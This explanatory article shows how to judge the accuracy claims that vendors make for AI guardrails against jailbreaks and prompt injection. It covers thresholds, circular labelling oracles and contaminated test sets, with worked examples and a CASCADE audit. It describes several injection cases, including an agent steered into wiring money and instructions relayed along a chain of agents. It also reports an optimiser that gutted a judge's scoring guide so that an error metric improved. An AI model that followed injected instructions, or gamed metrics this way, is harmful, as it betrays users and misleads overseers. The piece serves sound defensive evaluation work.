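# How to assess safety claims that AI guardrail vendors make about their own products

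## What is an AI guardrail, and what do its vendors claim?

An AI guardrail is a component that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or planned actions, then allows them, blocks them or refers them to a person. Companies put guardrails around chatbots and agents (AI systems that use tools such as email, a browser or a payment service) because they cannot count on the model to refuse everything it should. Much of the demand comes from two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its rules forbid. A prompt injection is text meant to make the system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's, and it is often placed in material the system reads during a task, such as a web page or an incoming email. Many guardrails also screen for hate speech, personal data or false statements.

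Cloud providers, security firms and AI developers all offer guardrails and advertise them with percentages. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* puts the number of products in the hundreds and reports that vendors routinely claim accuracy of 95 to 98% or better. Mindgard sells guardrail testing, so it benefits when buyers distrust those numbers. Vendors' own pages do show figures of that size, but it is hard to tell what they are percentages of.

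### Where guardrails sit and how they decide

Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry platform place checks at four points: the user's input, the call an agent proposes to make to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks are available only for agents. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a guardrail that checks tool calls, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the agent tries to look up the weather and also to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient. The guardrail compares each proposed action with the request and stops the transfer. A good catch rate on user prompts is not evidence that a product can catch actions the user didn't request.

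The simplest guardrails are pattern rules, which look for fixed words or formats, such as the layout of a card number. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers write such patterns for sensitive data in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Rules take little compute and are predictable, but they miss anything nobody wrote a rule for. A trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples and then scores each new text. Meta's free classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, comes in versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters, both tiny by current standards.

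OpenAI's check uses a general-purpose language model to read the conversation and decide whether the action fits the user's goal. This method is flexible but slow, taking a median of about 1.5 seconds per check on the default model. Layered products combine several of these methods. *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall as a combination of a jailbreak detector, a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. When the vendor of a layered product reports a single percentage, a reader should ask which layer produced that result.

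### Four kinds of verdict

Suppose a tester gives a guardrail 1,000 items, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are harmless. (How the tester knows which are which is a serious question, but take it as settled for now.) If the guardrail can only flag an item or let it through, every verdict lands in one of four cells:

| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (100) | 90 caught | 10 missed |
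| Harmless (900) | 45 false alarms | 855 rightly passed |

Everything else is division.

- Catch rate, the share of attacks that the guardrail flags: 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%. Other names for it are recall, sensitivity and detection rate.
- False-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags: 45 / (45 + 855) = 5%.
- Precision, the share of flagged items that really are attacks: 90 / (90 + 45) = 66.7%.
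- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right: (90 + 855) / 1,000 = 94.5%.

So a vendor could truthfully call this product 94.5% accurate even though one in three of its alarms is false. Accuracy is the easiest of the four measures to misread. A guardrail that never flagged anything would miss all 100 attacks and still be 90% accurate, because the other 900 items were harmless.

Catch rate uses only the top row of the table and false-positive rate only the bottom row, so neither depends on the share of attacks in the test. Precision and accuracy use both rows, so they do. If a tester runs the same guardrail on 500 attacks and 500 harmless items, and its catch rate and false-positive rate stay the same, precision rises to 94.7% and accuracy falls to 92.5%.

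Test results don't always fit into four cells. Some guardrails refer doubtful items to a person, and the vendor has to decide whether a referral counts as a catch. An attack must also get past the model's own safety training to succeed, so *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, separates the share of attacks that get past the guardrail from the share that end in harmful output from the whole system. A vendor that reports only the second share credits its guardrail with stopping attacks the model would have refused anyway.

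### Moving the threshold

A classifier usually returns a score, often between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the guardrail flags an item. Here is the same imaginary guardrail, on the same 1,000 items, at three settings:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98 | 180 | 98% | 20% | 35.3% | 81.8% |
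| 0.5 | 90 | 45 | 90% | 5% | 66.7% | 94.5% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 9 | 70% | 1% | 88.6% | 96.1% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Accuracy is highest in the bottom row, where the guardrail misses 30 out of 100 attacks. A vendor with this table could advertise "98% of attacks caught", "96.1% accuracy" and "1% false positives" on one page. Each figure would be true, but no single threshold would give a customer all three.

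Real detectors also face a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, tried the whole range of thresholds on a detector built from the small language model DeBERTa-v3. No threshold both kept false alarms on difficult harmless text to 5% and caught at least half of the attacks. A second detector, built from DistilBERT, caught only 78.9% of attacks when its false alarms were kept to 5%. These are best-case results because the search for thresholds used the correct answers.

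OpenAI ran the same test with six of its models as the judge and published, among other things, each model's ROC AUC, which is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless item. Despite a respectable-looking ROC AUC of 0.943, gpt-4.1-nano caught none of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. At the same rate, the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, caught 98.6%.

Fixing the false-positive rate and then comparing catch rates is a sensible way around the problem. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) argues for this method and criticises published evaluations for often hiding the threshold or tuning it separately for each dataset. Goehausen and Sousa were testing their own company's detector against competitors, and in a few comparisons they had to assume a 1% false-positive rate for a rival, Lakera, because it had not published one. Even this method makes detectors look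 slightly better than they are. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the same harmless items that it then scores, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors because a real deployment has to choose its threshold in advance.

Many products let the customer choose how strictly to filter, but vendors use the same labels differently. In Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, "High" flags only near-certain violations, while in AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* it means the strongest filtering. Microsoft's Prompt Shields returns only true or false for each attack type, so a tester has no score to use for trying other thresholds. A claim that omits the setting could describe a product that behaves quite differently from the one the buyer switches on.

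### What vendors claim

AWS says its guardrail helps block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*, an AWS blog post from April 2025, describes the same 88% as "accuracy". In the worked example, the share of harmful content blocked and the accuracy were different numbers, 90% and 94.5%, and AWS doesn't give enough information to tell which it means. Its other headline figure, 99%, is for a tool that checks a model's answers against written rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes this figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". A buyer worried about false answers would want to know what share of false answers the tool catches.

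Specialist security firms make similar claims. CrowdStrike's *Secure AI agents at runtime*, a 2026 product page, advertises 99% "detection efficacy", a term that matches none of the four measures. Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* reports a score on a benchmark called PINT and a false-positive rate. NeuralTrust published several pages of results in July 2026.

| Vendor and product | Figure | Test material | Tester | Missing |
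|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, content filters | Up to 88% of harmful text and images blocked | No details | No details | Threshold, false-positive rate |
| AWS, Automated Reasoning checks | Up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses | No details | No details | Share of wrong responses caught |
| CrowdStrike, Falcon Guardian | 99% detection efficacy for prompt attacks | Internal benchmark | CrowdStrike | Threshold, false-positive rate, choice of attacks |
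| Lakera, Lakera Guard | 97.7% PINT score, 0.16% false positives | PINT; no details of the harmless traffic | No details | Version, threshold, who built the test |
| NeuralTrust, jailbreak detector | 92% caught, 2.3% false positives | 21,600 prompts in nine languages, half of them attacks | NeuralTrust | Precision where attacks are rare |
| OpenAI, Prompt Injection Detection | 98.6% caught at 1% false positives | 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of them attacks | OpenAI | The threshold behind the 1%, who labelled the cases |

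The first three rows have no false-positive rate. Without one, a catch rate means very little, because a guardrail that blocks everything catches 100% of attacks. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in academic work, where evaluations often measure only how many attacks a guardrail stops and overlook the harmless queries it blocks.

NeuralTrust's claim is by far the most detailed. The company reports results at three thresholds and admits that the ranking on the same page, which puts NeuralTrust ahead of AWS and Microsoft, comes from a test with a "home-field advantage". Its catch rate is also the lowest among the four vendors that report on prompt attacks, and the others' higher rates may partly reflect how they were measured.

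Free, downloadable models are not much easier to judge. Meta's model card for the smaller version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, reports its catch rate at a 1% false positive rate, which is good practice. But Meta measured this on a "private benchmark", so outsiders can't rerun the test even though they can run the model. Google mostly avoids numbers. The 2026 entries in Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* repeatedly announce better accuracy or fewer false positives without giving any figures.

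### The parts of a claim

A complete claim about the imaginary guardrail might read: "Version 3.2, set to flag anything that scores above 0.5, caught 90% of 100 prompt injections in emails and flagged 5% of 900 ordinary emails from a bank's inbox. Two analysts who had not seen the guardrail's verdicts decided which emails were attacks. An outside laboratory ran the test, and the vendor paid for it."

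A reader needs all eight parts of that sentence: the product version, the threshold, the attacks, the benign set (the harmless test cases), the oracle (whatever determines the correct answer for each case), the base rate (the share of items that really are attacks), who ran the test, and who paid for it.

The choice of attacks can greatly change a detector's test results. NeuralTrust's detector caught 99% of the easiest family of jailbreaks in its test and 75% of the hardest, so a vendor could get almost any number in between by changing the mix. The choice of harmless prompts matters just as much. At the same threshold, the same detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of harmless prompts written for airlines and 5.7% of those written for energy companies. An energy company that plans for the headline rate of 2.3% would get more than twice as many false alarms as it expected. In autumn 2025, Lakera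 reported false-positive rates as low as 0.1 to 0.2% after tuning its models to each customer's data. Tuning is a fair service to sell, but those rates don't show how an untuned product would perform.

The oracle, which decides which cases were attacks, is easy to forget because a results table presents its decisions as fact. If the oracle is the guardrail itself or a model that misses the same attacks, those attacks are never counted. The base rate, the share of cases that are attacks, matters because half the cases in tests like OpenAI's and NeuralTrust's are attacks, a higher share than in any ordinary inbox. The payer should be listed separately from the tester, since an outside laboratory may still be working for the vendor. Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* (2026) has five questions for buyers, which cover datasets, thresholds and independent validation, but none is about who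 paid for the testing.

### Why buyers seldom check for themselves

Google recommends that buyers test a guardrail before buying it, using a representative set of known good and bad examples, and OpenAI provides free software for such tests. But OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* requires a dataset in which every case is already labeled with the right verdict, which the buyer doesn't have. The buyer can get harmless cases from its own logs if somebody has time to read and label them, but it would need a lot of them. At Lakera's advertised false alarm rate of 0.16%, a trial on 1,000 harmless messages would produce one or two false alarms, which is hardly enough to tell whether a good result is due to the product or to chance.

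Attacks are harder to come by. According to Mindgard, customers usually end up testing with the vendor's own methods, because few have the expertise to write realistic attacks and so they ask the vendor how to test. This account is self-interested but plausible. Customers can also use public benchmarks, but vendors know these well and have made sure that their products do well on them.

A buyer's test covers only one version of a guardrail, and the vendor may replace that version. On September 18, 2026, Google made version 3 of its filters the "Stable" one in most regions, and every customer on that setting moved to it automatically. A company there that tested the Stable filter in August would have been running a different filter by October. It could have pinned the old version number, but in most regions only until December 17, when Google retires versions 1 and 2.

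## Who decided which test cases were really attacks?

The labels that mark a vendor's test cases as attacks or harmless can come from a person, a written rule, another AI model, or an observed outcome, such as whether an agent sent the money. The text of a test case is often not enough to label it correctly. An email that asks an assistant to forward an invoice could be a routine request or a prompt injection, depending on who sent it and what that person is allowed to ask for.

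An oracle, the source of a test's labels, is circular if it depends on the guardrail under test or shares its blind spots. The test then measures how well the guardrail agrees with itself or with a similar system. Even an honest evaluator can end up with a circular oracle, because correct labels are expensive and the guardrail's own output is free.

### How a guardrail ends up marking its own test

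Suppose a vendor has 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. Its guardrail flags 70 of the attacks and 9 of the harmless prompts, so the true catch rate is 70% and the true false-positive rate is 1%. The vendor doesn't know this, because nobody has labelled the prompts.

The crudest solution is to use the guardrail's own verdicts as the labels. The 79 prompts it flagged then all count as attacks, so it scores 100% with no false alarms, and the 30 attacks it missed count as harmless prompts. Hardly anyone would publish that, but milder versions of the mistake are easy to make. A vendor might build its attack set from prompts that its product blocked last year, or ask staff to recheck only the cases where the guardrail and the existing label disagree. Every correction will then raise the guardrail's score, because mistakes that the guardrail and the label share are never reviewed. *CourtGuard*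 (2026), which presents a guardrail built on language models, lists violations that the guardrail found among cases labelled safe in public benchmarks. The guardrail may well be right about them, since benchmarks do contain errors, but its verdicts also determined which labels were questioned.

A vendor can also ask a language model to label the prompts. If this judge shares a base model or much of its training data with the guardrail, it will tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose it recognises the 70 attacks that the guardrail caught and 10 of the 30 that it missed, but also labels as attacks the 9 harmless prompts that the guardrail wrongly flagged. The judge has then labelled 89 prompts as attacks, and the guardrail flagged 79 of them. That gives a catch rate of 88.8%, again with no false alarms. This figure misleads buyers more than the 100% does, because it is believable.

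The judge in this example is fairly good, with 29 mistakes in 1,000 cases, or 97.1% accuracy. A judge that made the same number of mistakes of each kind, but at random, would on average overlook 14 attacks that the guardrail caught and 6 that it missed. Its false alarms would almost never coincide with the guardrail's.

| Who labels the prompts | Labelled as attacks | Of these, flagged | Measured catch rate | Measured false-positive rate |
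|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect oracle | 100 | 70 | 70% | 1% |
| The guardrail itself | 79 | 79 | 100% | 0% |
| A judge that shares its mistakes | 89 | 79 | 88.8% | 0% |
| An equally accurate judge with unrelated mistakes | 89 | 56 | 62.9% | 2.5% |

The unrelated judge makes the guardrail look worse than it is. So when a vendor says its judge is 97% accurate, the reader still can't tell whether the guardrail's result is too high or too low, or by how much, because that depends on whose mistakes the judge repeats.

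Labelling test cases by rule can also make a test circular. A vendor might generate text from a set of templates and label all of it as attacks. If its guardrail looks for the wording of those templates, it will score very well, because "attack" in this test means little more than text made from them.

Finally, a vendor can run the prompts through other companies' products and label a prompt an attack if enough of them flag it. An attack that they all miss is then labeled harmless, and a guardrail that correctly catches it is marked down for a false alarm.

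### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers call this fault incorporation bias. It occurs when the test under study (the index test) is part of what settles the diagnosis (the reference standard). *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of researchers who want to know whether a hand x-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery, and who use the surgery itself as the reference standard. Surgeons look at the x-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the x-ray influences the result it is judged against. The article finds the same fault in three studies of how police recognise drug impairment, where the field sobriety test was both the index test and part of the reference standard.

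The bias exaggerates both the catch rate and the share of healthy people whom the test rightly clears, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. It can occur even when a person makes the judgement. A doctor who knows that a scan came back positive may search harder for disease, and a person labelling prompts with the guardrail's verdict on the screen could easily do the same. The bias can also favour a rival test. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, and in 10 of them the test used for comparison was also part of the reference standard. The equivalent in a comparison of guardrails would be to use one competitor's product to label the cases for all of them.

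An independent oracle can still be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, on software that looks for infection around tooth roots in x-rays, separates independence from accuracy. A specialist who reads a 3D scan without seeing the x-ray is independent of the x-ray, but such scans miss about one in ten cases. If experts instead label the same x-ray that the software reads, the developer can fairly claim that the software agrees with experts about the image, but not that it detects the disease. By the same logic, the vendor in the worked example could truthfully advertise 88.8% agreement with a named judge model.

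*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, November 2026) applied this line of thought to guardrails. It calls the problem "criterion contamination" and treats incorporation bias as a related problem, since a label can share features with a detector without containing its verdict. The paper examined DonkeyRail, a public tool meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents. DonkeyRail flags a reply that overlaps too much with the records the agent has read. In DonkeyRail's stored test set of 2,995 cases, the labels exactly matched the presence of one fixed phrase. The tool had a ROC AUC of 0.998 on those labels.

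Xiao then used an oracle that depended on neither the phrase nor the overlap. Three agents passed emails along a chain, and one email contained an instruction to do a harmless sum and pass the instruction on. Xiao counted a reply as a working attack only if the next two agents both did the sum, each with a new number so that neither could copy an earlier answer. DonkeyRail missed 8 of the 19 working attacks and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. It flagged every reply that correctly quoted a text or reused a template as the user had asked. Over two rounds of the experiment, its ROC AUC for separating working attacks from failed ones was 0.76. For separating working attacks from legitimate replies, it was 0.53, which is barely better than chance.

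As Xiao points out, the drop from 0.998 doesn't measure the effect of the labels alone, because the emails also differed. A short proof in the paper isolates the effect of the labels. In it, the detector gives every item a random score between 0 and 1, and the flawed oracle labels an item an attack if its score is above 0.5. Measured against those labels, the detector's ROC AUC is 1. If the labels are right for a random fraction *a* of items, a real attack scores above 0.5 with probability *a*, and a harmless item does so with probability 1 − *a*. The probability that the attack scores above 0.5 and the harmless item below it is *a*². If both scores fall on the same side of 0.5, the attack has the higher score half the time, which adds *a*(1 − *a*). The sum is *a*, which is the detector's ROC AUC against the true labels. A perfect score against the flawed labels is therefore compatible with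 any real performance, unless somebody finds out how often the labels are right.

### When the judge is a language model

The clearest measurements of circular judges come from research on search engines, where people have traditionally decided which documents are relevant to a query. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) took the systems entered in a 2024 research competition and re-sorted their results with Umbrela, a judge built on a language model. The re-sorted results were better than the originals by human labels, but Umbrela's scores exaggerated how good they were. Umbrela gave twelve systems more than 0.95 out of 1, while their scores from human labels were between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela had judged the original systems reasonably well, but after the re-sorting, its scores and the human labels disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs,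 more than twice the original rate.

This can happen to a whole field. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes the steps. Researchers show that a judge agrees with people about current systems. Developers then find that the judge's signals improve their products, so they build those signals in. The same judge keeps scoring the new products and increasingly gives them higher scores for resembling it, while the leaderboard still appears sound. Guardrail vendors could have the same problem if they train small classifiers on a large model's labels and then use that model to grade the result, because the classifiers will also have learned the model's mistakes.

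Using several judges, or a judge from another company, helps less than it seems to. Models from different companies share much of their training text, and a developer can train a product against a panel of judges just as it can against a single judge. The same page proposes collecting new human judgements on the current products in every round. The University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* adds that better instructions to the judge will not solve the problem. It recommends that experts write down what a good answer must contain and use a model only to match answers against those requirements.

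If a vendor tunes a product to improve a faulty score, the product will gradually take on the score's faults. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimiser that was supposed to bring an LLM judge's ratings closer to those of human experts by rewriting the judge's instructions. The optimiser deleted the entire scoring guide, and the judge stopped producing usable ratings. The software then filled in 3 out of 5 for every rating, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points.

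None of these results comes from a commercial guardrail. For safety judges in particular, *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites an audit that compared their verdicts with 6,642 human-verified labels. The judges did substantially worse on ambiguous cases and on material unlike what they were used to, both of which attackers often produce.

### What happened in antivirus

Antivirus researchers faced this problem years before guardrails existed. They needed to know which family a malicious program belonged to, and the easiest source was the names that antivirus products gave it. *AVCLASS* (Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that collects those names, cleans them up and picks the most common one. The tool scored up to 93.9 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall to measure how well it grouped related files.

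In *MOTIF*, Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) tested the tool on 3,095 malicious files that human analysts had described in published reports. Its F1 score fell to 71.6, and it gave the correct family name for only 46.78% of the files. A majority vote of antivirus products was correct for 62.10%, but that figure excludes 1,198 files without a majority. Counting those as failures would lower it to 38%.

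Two of the datasets behind AVClass's earlier scores took their labels from antivirus votes, and AVClass makes its predictions from a very similar vote. Joyce and colleagues call those scores "likely artificially high". Circular labels can't explain the whole gap, though. Their collection was harder, with more families and more recent Windows malware, and AVClass had also scored above 90 on a dataset labeled from analysts' reports. Guardrails do something closer to deciding whether a file is malicious, which is easier than naming its family.

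A vote among antivirus engines is reliable only to the extent that the engines judge independently. Antivirus companies license each other's engines, buy each other and copy each other's results, so *ClarAVy* (2025), a newer labelling tool, counts related products that give the same answer as a single vote. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues followed 65 engines for more than a year and found groups whose verdicts were correlated. They warn that this doesn't necessarily mean the engines copy each other, since several may react to the same outside blacklist.

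In early 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky ran the best-known test of copying. It created 20 harmless files, told its own product to flag 10 of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many companies' products and shares the results. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were flagging the 10 files, according to Kaspersky's own account, Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. A German computer magazine had already tried this with a single file, which more than 20 scanners eventually flagged.

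Kaspersky acknowledged that some of the detections probably came from over-sensitive software. Its account doesn't include the number of detections for the 10 files it had left alone, which would have shown how many. Its competitor ESET was sceptical, noting in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that one had merely marked them as suspicious. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, later told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar experiment and reached the same conclusion as Kaspersky. That article also covers a Reuters report in which former employees accused Kaspersky of going on to sabotage competitors, which its founder denied.

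Kaspersky blamed the tests more than the companies that copied. Testers with hundreds of thousands of files couldn't check them all, so they counted a file as malicious if enough products flagged it. A company that correctly ignored a harmless file then lost points, and the easiest way to regain those points was to copy the other products' verdicts. This repeats the search engine example, with antivirus products in place of the judge. Kaspersky and ESET soon jointly recommended small, properly checked test sets in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*.

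### Can a cheaper oracle be good enough?

The obvious objection is that nobody has time to check every test case. Joyce and colleagues cite a figure of about ten hours for a human analyst to fully examine an unfamiliar malicious program. Prompts are much quicker to read, but there are far more of them. Even Wahi, who argues against treating a model as an oracle, used model-written labels for 39 of the 54 software projects in one benchmark, because there would have been no benchmark without them.

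People also disagree, and sometimes the rules permit two answers. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at Reddit, argue this in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* using more than 193,000 of its moderation decisions. Measured against human moderators, an AI moderator had an F1 of only 45.7%, but a judge model found 92.3% of its decisions defensible under the written rules. These figures exaggerate the gap, because F1 ignores posts that the AI rightly left up and the 92.3% includes them. Among posts that the AI left up but people removed, the judge model found about 80% of the AI's decisions defensible.

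O'Herlihy and Català know that this looks circular, and they offer four defences. The first is that a judge biased towards the AI moderator would have found few of the moderator's decisions defensible. That seems backwards, since a biased judge would excuse more of them. The second is that when they showed the judge more detailed versions of the same rules, the share of decisions it called ambiguous fell from 18.2% to 7.4%. This is decent evidence that the judge uses the rules, but not that it applies them correctly. The third compares two signals that both come from the judge. Only the fourth checks the judge against people, 121 of whom rated 30 cases. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the judge's. This is encouraging, but 30 cases are too few to confirm that four out of five apparent misses weren't misses.

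A validated judge can be used, but the validation has to show that it agrees with people on individual cases, not only on how systems rank. Dietz and colleagues cite research on chatbots in which automatic and human scores ranked the systems identically, while their agreement on individual answers was as low as 0.12. For a guardrail, the prompts to check by hand are those that both the guardrail and the judge passed, because these include any attacks that both missed. A random sample of a few hundred would give at least a rough idea of how many such attacks there are, provided that they aren't too rare.

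AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces a benchmark of 14,822 pieces of code, some with real security flaws and some that only look dangerous. It tests AI models as code reviewers rather than testing guardrails, but AWS explains its labels far better than it explains the 88% it advertises for its own guardrail. Several reviewers check each label without seeing each other's verdicts, and people settle what remains unresolved. AWS never changes a disputed label but moves the case to an unscored pool, so a mistaken objection can remove a valid case from scoring but can't add a wrong label. People then checked 100 of the scored cases and found no errors.

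Disputed cases are often the hard ones, so dropping them can raise a vendor's score. AWS scores 9,695 of the 14,822 cases and doesn't say how many of the others it set aside because of disputes. In the worked example, if reviewers disagreed about 20 of the 30 attacks that the guardrail missed and the vendor dropped them, the catch rate would rise from 70% to 87.5% even if every label were correct. Similarly, medical researchers overstate a test's catch rate if they leave out patients whose diagnosis nobody confirmed and most of those patients tested negative, as *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains. AWS also makes its test harder by discarding cases that models find easy, and none of the 12 models it tested kept both kinds of error below 10%. A vendor that drops disputed cases without also dropping easy ones will get an easier test. It could avoid suspicion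 by publishing its score both with and without the disputed cases.

Some test cases can be judged by their effects, without an opinion from a person or a model. Zhu and colleagues ran their malicious test programs on an isolated computer to confirm that they did damage, and Xiao watched what the next agents did. A vendor whose product protects agents can do the same by checking, for example, whether money was transferred. This won't work for hate speech, because no event can show whether a message is hateful.

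### How to spot a circular oracle

A buyer can find most of these faults without access to the test data:

- The vendor doesn't say who or what labelled the cases, as with OpenAI's test of its prompt injection check.
- The attacks are ones that the product blocked for customers. "We stopped two million attacks" can't include any that got through.
- The judge and the guardrail come from the same developer, share a base model, or learned from the same labels. If the vendor names only one of the two models, ask for the other.
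- A trivial rule does almost as well as the product. On DonkeyRail's original labels, a single cutoff on one measure of word overlap caught 1,491 of 1,495 attacks and raised 23 false alarms on 1,500 harmless cases. When a test is that easy, the labels probably follow the same surface feature as the detector.
- The vendor corrected labels after it saw the results, and looked only at the cases its product got "wrong".
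- People checked the labels, but the vendor doesn't say how many cases they checked or whether they could see the guardrail's verdict.
- The number of scored cases is smaller than the number collected, with no explanation of what happened to the rest.

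## What does a score on the vendor's own test set show?

Even if every label in a vendor's test is correct, the score can still be too high, because the vendor also chose the attacks and the harmless texts. This can happen without any cheating, since people who build a guardrail tend to test it on the attacks they built it to stop.

### How an honest test becomes an easy one

A team that designs a guardrail usually starts from a list of known attacks. It writes rules or collects training examples for them, and later builds its test from much the same list. An attack the team never thought of is missing from both the product and the test, so it can't lower the score.

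Random splitting can also inflate a score. Developers often split a collection of prompts at random, train on one part and test on the other. The two parts share no prompts, but they come from the same sources, and a detector can learn what each source looks like. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, measured this effect in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) by training detectors on 18 combined datasets containing 105,000 prompts. One detector had a ROC AUC of 0.996 with a random split, but 0.912 when Fomin tested it on each dataset in turn after training it only on the others. For detectors built on four different language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

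In eleven of the datasets, every prompt had the same label. A detector that recognised the style of the Enron email archive, for example, could classify a text as harmless without checking for an attack. The source was easy to recognise, as a separate classifier identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time. But scores also dropped on datasets that mixed attacks with harmless text, so this shortcut can't fully explain the lower scores.

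Near-duplicate prompts make a test set look bigger than it is. Suppose a vendor thinks of 10 attacks and has a language model write 10 versions of each. A guardrail that recognises 9 of the 10 attacks will catch about 90 of the 100 prompts. The vendor can report a 90% catch rate on 100 attacks, but it has tested only 10 distinct ones, and missing one more would have lowered the rate to about 80%.

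A test can also be too easy because its attacks and harmless prompts are too different, a fault medical researchers call spectrum bias. If the attacks are requests for bomb-making instructions and the harmless prompts are requests for banana bread recipes, a filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" gets a perfect score. But the filter would also block a student's question about the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

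Tuning a guardrail's threshold on the test set inflates its score, because the chosen threshold does well on those cases partly by luck. The effect is small when the vendor tunes one threshold on thousands of cases, but it grows if the vendor tunes a separate threshold for each of several small datasets.

### The CASCADE audit

Vendors rarely publish enough for outsiders to see these faults. Two academics, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), looked for them in their own product, CASCADE, a guardrail for agents that connect to tools through a common standard. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, they reviewed every decision CASCADE made in a test. The guardrail combines pattern rules, a comparison with stored example texts, an optional review by a language model, and a guard for outputs. It can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person.

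Of the 5,000 test texts, 3,479 were attacks and 1,521 were harmless. Without the language model, CASCADE flagged 94.77% of the attacks and 11.70% of the harmless texts, counting referrals as flags.

But 3,281 of the texts (65.6%) consisted of another text inside one of five wrappers, fixed passages that imitate the messages agents exchange with tools. Four of the wrappers contained suspicious phrases of their own and appeared only around attacks. The fifth was neutral and appeared only around harmless texts, so the wrapper alone was enough to identify a wrapped text's label. A rule that checked only the wrapper caught 72.84% of all the attacks with no false positives. CASCADE's separate rule engine, which has 93 patterns, caught 61.05%, with a false-positive rate of 6.05%.

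Almost all of the wrapped texts also appeared in the test without a wrapper, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could compare CASCADE's verdicts on the same words in both forms:

| | Flagged without wrapper | Flagged with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts (747 pairs) | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Attacks (2,493 pairs) | 86.0% | 98.0% |

The wrappers made CASCADE look better on both attacks and harmless texts. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, it caught 85.84% of attacks and had a false-positive rate of 21.13%, nearly twice the rate for the whole test. Templates are an easy way to enlarge a test set, and they don't have to distort the results this much. A vendor can put the same neutral wrappers around both kinds of text and report the unwrapped results separately.

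Exact copies distorted the rates less. More than a quarter of the texts were surplus copies, but removing them changed the catch rate and the false-positive rate by half a percentage point or less. The copies still made the results look more certain than they were, because the 5,000 texts came from at most 1,286 independent ones.

The overlap with CASCADE's own reference material was harder to spot. CASCADE uses 561 distinct example texts for comparison, and 412 of them were also in the test. Among unwrapped attacks, it caught 92.41% of those it had as examples and 83.18% of the rest. In an earlier version of their paper, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş concluded that the overlap had not inflated the results, because the catch rate rose slightly when they removed the shared texts. But those texts were mostly unwrapped, the hardest kind for CASCADE to catch, so removing them made the test easier.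 The researchers had also chosen CASCADE's thresholds using texts from the same test, so none of these figures shows how it would do on new material.

#### Two ways to count a referral

CASCADE's results also depend on whether a referral to a person counts as a flag:

| Version | What counts as a flag | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Share of all texts referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without language model | Blocks and referrals | 94.77% | 11.70% | 68.5% |
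| Without language model | Blocks only | 0.80% | 1.51% | 68.5% |
| With language model | Blocks and referrals | 94.77% | 11.70% | 38.6% |
| With language model | Blocks only | 42.28% | 4.73% | 38.6% |

The version in these two rows sends two out of three texts to a person, which would be unworkable for most companies. A careless vendor could still advertise it as excellent by quoting the 94.77% from the first row and the 1.51% from the second. If referrals count as flags, the versions with and without the language model have identical results, although the model turned 1,492 referrals into blocks.

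#### What actually ran

The published description of CASCADE contained several errors, which the two developers found only by comparing individual records. The rule engine they had tested separately wasn't the one used in the full system. The one in the full system flagged 52.66% of harmless texts, so the later layers were mostly correcting its false alarms.

According to the description, CASCADE blocks any text whose score reaches a threshold. Without the language model, that rule blocked 24 of the first 48 texts and none of the next 4,952, because a component that sets the thresholds behaved differently while it was warming up. CASCADE blocked twelve attacks early on, but when identical copies came up later, it referred them instead of blocking them.

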